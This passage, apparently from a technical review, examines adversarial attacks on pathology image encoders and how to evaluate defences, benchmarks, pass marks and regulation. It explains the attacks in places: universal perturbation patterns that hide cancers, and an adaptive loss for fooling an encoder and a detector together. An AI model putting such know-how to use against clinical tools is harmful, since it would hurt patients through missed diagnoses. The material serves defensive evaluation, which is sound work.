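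Secrecy may not protect the tokens for long. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train their own set, since training takes fewer than 200 updates. They could also train several sets and average the gradients over them, as with random noise. A benchmark should include this attack and one that uses the defender's actual tokens, in case they leak.

Wang and colleagues trained tokens separately for each pathology encoder and tested them against the universal pattern built on UNI2-h:

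| Encoder | Clean accuracy, without → with tokens | Accuracy under the pattern, without → with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 97.4% → 97.3% | 12.3% → 14.4% |
| Virchow | Not stated | 24.5% → 19.9% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% → 97.2% | 48.7% → 9.96% |

The tokens barely helped UNI2-h and left Prov-GigaPath at the level of guessing, even though its clean accuracy improved. They failed against a pattern that, as far as the article describes, was made without regard to them, so an adaptive attack could only make the results worse. The pattern had a budget of 20 levels, much larger than the eight that Pulfer and colleagues used, and Wang and colleagues don't state which budget they trained the tokens for. Training for a smaller budget could explain why the tokens gave little protection, but not why they did harm.

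Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra parameters create new weaknesses. Testing the protected Prov-GigaPath with random noise at the same perturbation budget would be a useful control. If the noise also ruins its performance, the tokens have made the encoder fragile in general; if not, they have made it more vulnerable to this adversarial pattern in particular.

### Detecting attacked tiles

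Software can reject an attacked tile instead of correcting it. Wang and colleagues trained a network of 0.69 million parameters to recognise attacked tiles. It caught 99.66% of them and passed 98.69% of clean tiles. A larger network of 17.42 million parameters caught 99.78% and passed 99.52%.

These figures apply to the kind of universal pattern that the detectors were trained to recognise. The article describes no test on noise generated by a method not used in training or designed to evade the detectors. Recognising a fixed pattern is a weak test, because the pattern is easy to recover by averaging many attacked tiles.

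An adaptive attacker would try to fool the encoder and the detector together. If *q* is the detector's estimate of the probability that a tile is attacked, the attacker could maximise

$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert^2-\lambda\,q(x+\delta)$$

The constant λ sets the weight given to evading the detector, and the evaluator should try a wide range of values. An attacker without access to the detector could train a similar one. The attack succeeds on a tile if the detector passes the tile and the model gets it wrong.

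Even a low false-alarm rate per tile can produce many false alarms on a whole slide. On a clean slide of 5,000 tiles, the small detector would flag about 66 tiles and the larger one about 24. An attack on every tile would still stand out, because nearly all 5,000 would trigger an alarm, but an attack on a single tile would be indistinguishable from the false alarms. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that one tile can be enough to change a diagnosis. Evaluations of a detector should therefore report how many clean slides it rejects, and how many attacked slides it misses at each number of altered tiles.

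### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the encoder itself. Each training step adds noise chosen to increase the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the noisy images. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2025) introduces HSAT, which adapts this method to pathology without using diagnostic labels.

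HSAT relies on the fact that tiles belong to slides and slides belong to patients. For each tile *i* and each level *l*, it defines a set *H_l*(*i*) of images that should have similar embeddings. At the tile level these are altered copies of the same tile, at the slide level they are tiles from the same slide, and at the patient level they are tiles from the same patient. The loss at each level is

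$$L_l=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|H_l(i)|}\sum_{j\in H_l(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{p\ne i}e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}$$

where *z* is an embedding and τ a constant that controls how strongly the loss separates similar images from dissimilar ones. The loss is low when a tile's embedding is closer to those of its matching images than to the rest of the batch. A five-step PGD attack with a budget of eight levels raises the sum of the three losses, and the training update then lowers it.

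Malik and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and classified tiles with a nearest-neighbour head. They compared HSAT with the same training without attacks, and with HSAT-Patch, which uses only the tile level. The table gives tile accuracy (%) under a ten-step attack.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 4 levels | PGD, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked images | 83.10 | 10.25 | 5.52 |
| HSAT-Patch | 44.84 | 44.67 | 44.23 |
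| HSAT | 66.43 | 64.07 | 57.18 |

HSAT still classified over half of the tiles correctly under attack at eight levels, but its clean accuracy fell by 16.7 points. For a user who cares only about the number of correct tiles, HSAT is better only if attackers alter more than about 24% of tiles, which is far more than hospital incidents suggest.

The attacked scores may also be too high. When Malik and colleagues started HSAT-Patch from weights pretrained on everyday photographs, it scored 50.80% on clean tiles and 51.08% under the four-level attack. An attacker who knows the labels can leave a misclassified tile unchanged, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. This attack did not use labels. It only lowered the similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings, so it could accidentally turn a wrong prediction into a correct one.

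A full-access attack should use the labels, aim at each wrong class in turn, and run for far more than ten steps. Until someone runs such a test, 57.18% is an upper limit on HSAT's robustness.

In the same table, all six of HSAT's ResNet-50 tile scores at four levels are the same to two decimal places whether training started from scratch or from pretrained weights, although the clean and eight-level scores differ. One set of four-level scores was probably copied by mistake.

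The method also may not work for current pathology encoders. Instead of H&E slides, Malik and colleagues used OpenSRH, a dataset of images of unstained brain tumour tissue from 303 patients. The convolutional networks they tested are far smaller than UNI2-h or Virchow2. HSAT also teaches an encoder to recognise which tiles share a slide or patient, which could strengthen the hospital signatures that PathoROB measures. The everyday-variation test should therefore also be run on any encoder trained this way.

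Protection against a familiar attack may not extend to an unfamiliar one. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained their kidney cancer models on PGD noise and also tested them with AdvDrop, which removes image detail instead of adding noise. The table shows the share of 450 tiles on which each attack succeeded, with PGD at the budget used in training and AdvDrop at its strongest setting.

| Network | PGD, before → after adversarial training | AdvDrop, before → after |
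|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 50.22% → 6.67% | 55.78% → 75.78% |
| Vision transformer | 14.44% → 3.78% | 45.11% → 64.44% |

Adversarial training made the ResNet50 and the transformer much harder to fool with PGD but easier to fool with AdvDrop. It made BiT, a larger convolutional network, more robust to both attacks, so adversarial training doesn't always increase vulnerability to AdvDrop. The protection against PGD disappeared when the attack budget was far above the one used in training. At ε = 0.1, adversarial training raised PGD's success rate from 64.00% to 72.44% on the ResNet50 and barely changed it on the transformer.

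A search in December 2026 found no pathology foundation model that its developers had trained on attacked images. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders to be robust to differences between hospitals, not to attacks. One reason for the lack of attack-trained models may be compute, since training with five attack steps per update takes about six times as much as ordinary training. Fine-tuning an existing encoder on attacked tiles would take much less compute than training a new one.

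### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the prediction, so its certified accuracy is a lower bound on its robust accuracy.

The basic method is randomised smoothing. The software adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved how large a change this vote can withstand. If the top class wins with probability *p* above one half, the prediction is safe within a radius of

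$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so the usual procedure, as *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes it, uses one set of noisy copies to choose the class and another to estimate a cautious lower bound on *p*. If the bound isn't above one half, the software declines to answer.

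The radius limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, so it is a poor match for a budget that limits each value separately. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel tile by one level gives a total change of 388. With noise of 64 levels, a quarter of the brightness range, and *p* = 0.99, the certified radius is only 149. This covers a change of 0.38 levels to every value, or four levels to fewer than 1% of the values. Certifying a change of one level to every value at the same *p* would require noise of about 167 levels, which would obscure the tissue.

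Smoothing is also slow. With 1,000 noisy copies per tile, a slide of 5,000 tiles needs five million encodings. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies certification to other medical images, and PromptSmooth, cited in *MVC-Bench* (2026), applies it to medical vision-language models. The same search found no certified results for a pathology foundation model.

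Whole slides allow a guarantee that takes less computation, because an attacker may alter only a few of their tiles. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) develops majority-vote certificates for inputs made of many parts, but a simpler vote needs no noise. Software can divide a slide of 5,000 tiles into 100 groups of 50, make a separate prediction for each group and take a majority vote. Each altered tile can change at most one vote, so if the result is 70 to 30, altering any 19 tiles by any amount still leaves the winner ahead. The software should assign tiles to groups by their coordinates, because otherwise discarding one tile could move others into different groups.

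This vote needs no extra encodings, but it suits some tasks better than others. A cancer's subtype should be recognisable in most groups that contain enough tumour. A tiny metastasis might appear in only one group and be outvoted 99 to 1, in which case the method would certify the false negative as robust.

### What a defence should submit

Organisers should publish results for the same encoder with and without the defence, on the same tiles. The attacker should know the method, the code and the training data. A secret key or random draw can stay hidden in the main test, but there should be a second test in which the attacker also knows any secret that the defender can't easily replace.

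| Evidence | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Results with the defence switched on, including at least one task that depends on fine detail, and the share of clean tiles and slides it rejects |
| Ordinary attacks | Robust accuracy under noise built on the unprotected encoder |
| Adaptive attacks | Robust accuracy under at least two attacks built with the defence in place, keeping the worse result for each tile |
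| Unseen attacks | Results for larger budgets, patterns from other encoders and at least one attack that doesn't add pixel noise |
| Image quality | Structural similarity and colour difference between the original and processed tile, plus a reading by pathologists if they will see the processed image |
| Cost | Training time, extra time and memory per slide, and the number of encodings per tile |
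| Certificate, if any | The type and size of change it covers, its confidence level and the share of tiles or slides it certifies |
| Code | A complete working copy of the defence, with weights and installation instructions |

Testing a defence fairly requires working code, because nobody can design a good adaptive attack on a defence that won't run. Carlini, Rando and colleagues selected 211 varied defence papers with public code but could reproduce only 46. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

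A defence's developer shouldn't be its only attacker, because they have little incentive to break it. Organisers can invite outside researchers and also use AI agents, which are cheap enough to run on every submission. In the 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of agents broke 87% of defences rewritten as exercises and 37% of those in their original research code. Agents have improved greatly since then. Organisers can accept a successful attack from any source, because anyone can check it.

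## Pass marks, upkeep and regulation

A ranking shows which of two encoders resists attacks better, but even the more robust one may miss most cancers under attack. A pass mark sets the minimum robustness required for use. It has to apply to a finished tool rather than an encoder, because the harm from an error depends on the task, the head and who checks the result.

### Deriving a pass mark

Suppose a tool reads *N* cancer cases a year, and an attacker tries to hide the cancer in a share *q* of them. The tool misses a share *M_c* of cancers on clean slides and *M_a* on attacked ones. A pathologist catches a share *h* of the tool's misses. The attacks then cause *Nq*(1 − *h*)(*M_a* − *M_c*) extra missed cancers a year. If a hospital will tolerate at most *T* of these, the highest acceptable miss rate under attack is

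$$M_a \le M_c + \frac{T}{N\,q\,(1-h)}$$

Every input in the following example is an assumption. The tool reads 10,000 cancer cases a year and misses 3% of them without an attack. The hospital tolerates one extra missed cancer every two years (*T* = 0.5).

| Assumed share of cases attacked | Pass mark if a pathologist catches 90% of misses | Pass mark if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | No limit | 53% missed |
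| 1 in 1,000 | 53% missed | 8% missed |
| 1 in 100 | 8% missed | 3.5% missed |

The pass mark ranges from 3.5% to no limit, mostly because nobody knows the attack rate to within a factor of ten. The pathologist's catch rate is also a guess. Wang and colleagues call an expert's independent reading the "ultimate safeguard" but do not measure how often experts overrule a wrong result. The catch rate could be well below 90% if pathologists spend less time on slides that the software has marked negative.

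Harm that is small on average can also be concentrated in a single incident. Suppose that once in 20 years someone adds a universal pattern to every slide for a week. This would affect about 192 cancer cases, or roughly 1 in 1,000 of those seen over the 20 years. A tool that just meets the 53% pass mark would miss nearly ten extra cancers that week, even though the long-run average would be only about half an extra missed cancer a year. A hospital may therefore want a second limit, on the harm from a single incident.

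A hospital can also meet its target by lowering *q*, for example with signed files, instead of buying a more robust tool. This option matters because current encoders would fail any strict pass mark. In THUNDER, even Midnight kept only about 15 F1 points under changes of about two levels.

Hardening the encoder may cause more missed cancers than it prevents. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared hardened photograph classifiers with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture had a known score, the hardened versions were 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the dataset and type of attack. If a pathology tool's sensitivity fell by four percentage points, it would miss 400 more of every 10,000 cancers. If one in 1,000 of those cases were attacked, perfect robustness could prevent at most ten misses. A pass mark for robustness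 therefore needs to be paired with a minimum clean accuracy.

Even if the model misses no cancers, a test needs 36 cancer patients with attacked slides to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 8%, and 85 to show that it is below 3.5%. A pass holds only until someone finds a better attack, so a certificate should name the attack version and include an expiry date.

### RobustBench as a precedent

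RobustBench, the public leaderboard for photograph classifiers hardened against attack, has no pass mark, but its maintainers have dealt with most of the practical problems of running a robustness benchmark. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, admit only classifiers that have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same answer for the same image, and don't run an optimisation loop inside each prediction. A defence that breaks these rules would need its own adaptive attack, which a standard test can't supply. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias research away from such defences, but chose them to keep the scores reliable.

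In pathology, the rules would allow a fixed blur or an adversarially trained encoder but exclude the random noise that Liu and colleagues added to slides. The rules would also exclude any tool that reads a random sample of tiles, which would be too strict. Organisers could avoid this by fixing the tile coordinates.

RobustBench allows changes of up to eight levels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, and up to four levels on ImageNet. These limits are the same for every input image size, because Croce and colleagues treat image preparation as part of the model's design. They run AutoAttack on each submission themselves, which took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours for the four models they timed. Repeating the test with different random seeds barely changed the scores.

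The most useful precedent is how Croce and colleagues revise a RobustBench entry. Square Attack had worked better than every gradient attack against Xiao and colleagues' network, so they ran it again with 30 restarts instead of one. Robust accuracy fell to 7.40%, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack and the 52.4% reported by the network's developers. They then added an automatic warning for when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Anyone with a better attack can submit it through the RobustBench website.

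By July 2026 the leaderboard held 186 hardened models in the four tracks that Bunzel analysed, none of them published after 2024. The leading model on CIFAR-10 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, up from 66.56% for the leader in 2021. The lack of recent entries could mean that research has slowed or that developers have stopped submitting. Either way, a leaderboard can stop receiving entries long before anyone solves its problem. Of the 186 entries, 156 are for CIFAR's tiny photographs.

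### Keeping the benchmark current

Hosting models is cheap. RobustBench stored more than 80 models in 24 gigabytes for two dollars a month. For pathology, rerunning attacks takes more resources than hosting. A 100-step version of THUNDER's attack would take about six days per encoder on one graphics card, or about 138 days for all 23 encoders.

Organisers could therefore release a new version of the attack suite once a year and rerun every model on it. If someone finds a stronger attack on a single model between releases, organisers should publish it but leave it out of the ranking. Researchers will probably attack popular encoders such as UNI2-h more often than obscure ones, so ranking each model by the strongest attack found against it would penalise the popular ones. Organisers can add the new attack to the next version and run it on every encoder.

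Hiding the test patterns and slides makes it harder to train for the test, but developers can still learn from repeated submissions. CRC-100K provides about 470 effective tiles, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If a developer submitted 20 equally good versions with independent errors, the best would score about 4.3 points too high by luck. The real gain would be smaller because similar versions tend to make the same errors, but a limit of a few submissions a year is still sensible.

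Organisers can check for training on the benchmark by comparing a model's score on a published pattern with its score on a new one built with the same settings. A model that does much better on the published pattern was probably trained on it.

Some developers will not release their weights. RobustBench requires developers to share them with the organisers but not with the public, and a pathology benchmark could do the same under a confidentiality agreement. The organisers could then run white-box attacks and repeat them when a new version appears. RobustBench also temporarily accepts results without the weights, but marks them "unverified" and may later remove them. That label would suit results from a company that insists on running the tests on its own computers.

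### Publishing attacks on medical systems

Publishing attack code lets other laboratories find mistakes in a benchmark and lets developers test a defence before they submit it. Keeping it secret would do little to stop a skilled attacker, because the standard attacks and many encoders are already public and a universal pattern takes only minutes to compute.

The argument for control is that an attacker with little skill could use a finished pattern. The attacker would need no graphics card, no knowledge of neural networks and no information about the patient, only a way to alter the files. Hospitals may also keep using a vulnerable tool for months after a pattern appears, because a manufacturer that replaces the encoder has to validate the product again.

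These arguments apply to different things, so organisers don't have to choose between them. They can publish the code, settings and scores immediately. They should hold back the patterns in current use and the random seeds that generated them, since anyone with the code and seeds could rebuild the patterns. Once a pattern built on a public encoder is no longer used for scoring, publishing it adds little risk and lets others check the old results. Publishing a pattern tuned against a product in clinical use is riskier, because outsiders may have no easy way to reproduce it themselves. Organisers should give it to the manufacturer and the regulator, and publish only a description until hospitals have a fix.

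### What regulators ask for

None of the main regulatory texts sets a numerical threshold for adversarial robustness. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. Manufacturers must declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but the paragraph requiring this does not mention accuracy under attack. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks.

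These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the July 2026 regulation that postponed them. The start date for medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of technical standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, so the requirements could take effect before the standards are ready. The rules could change again, since a separate proposal from December 2025 would make the EU's medical device regulations the primary framework for such products, according to Taylor Wessing.

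Under the postponement, a manufacturer that lawfully sells a system before the new deadline can keep selling that type afterwards without new obligations, provided the design doesn't change significantly. Replacing a fragile encoder could well count as a significant change, which would give the manufacturer a reason to keep the old one.

Any numbers would most likely appear in harmonised standards, since the law presumes that a manufacturer who follows one complies with the matching requirement. The drafts are late:

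| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems, including adversarial examples | Draft, sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft, comment period closed in January 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Applicable as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |

The dates come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the Serbian standards institute (ISS)'s record *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, and Digital Policy Alert. A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité gives the subject of prEN 18229-2 as transparency, so the robustness text may have moved to another document. The cybersecurity draft is the most worth following because DIN, the German standards body, says the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate.

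Those criteria will probably stay general, because the draft covers AI systems of every kind. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that general standards can't settle how to test robustness. They compare two classifiers that use similar networks to detect disease in images but need different tests. One detects kidney cancer and needs tests against several kinds of attack, while the other reads chest X-rays and mainly has to work on a new population. They propose standards for each field, linked to a repository that providers can help to update, because benchmarks can go out of date within months. A pathology benchmark would fit that scheme well.

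US law requires manufacturers of connected medical devices to show "reasonable assurance" that their products are secure, according to Hogan Lovells. The Food and Drug Administration's latest cybersecurity guidance, FDA (2026), covers device design, labelling and the documents manufacturers should submit. Its aim is for devices to be "sufficiently resilient" to threats, and its recommendations are non-binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats to consider but, like the 2026 guidance, sets no pass mark.

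The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks so that later standards and practice guides can use the same terms. A benchmark can use these terms to describe its attacker, but the taxonomy is not a regulation, and its terms cannot be used to decide how much robustness is enough.

### Should testing be mandatory?

Wang and colleagues call for mandatory robustness evaluations before pathology AI reaches patients. They argue that measuring accuracy alone does not reveal vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and that FDA-regulated products may also be vulnerable.

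DLA Piper reports that in November 2025 MedTech Europe, the medical device industry's trade association, complained that unclear and duplicative rules delay patients' access to new technology, and wanted the AI Act's high-risk duties postponed until August 2029. Tamponi and colleagues warn that vague general requirements could lead to superficial compliance. Croce and colleagues caution that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use, where attacks may be quite different.

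These objections count more heavily against a compulsory pass mark than against compulsory testing. A pass mark would rest on a guessed attack rate and could push developers towards encoders that miss more cancers in routine use to resist an attack that may never happen. Testing with a ready-made pattern costs little. Regulators could start by requiring manufacturers to report missed cancers and false alarms under a named version of the attack, alongside the accuracy figures they will already have to declare under Article 15.
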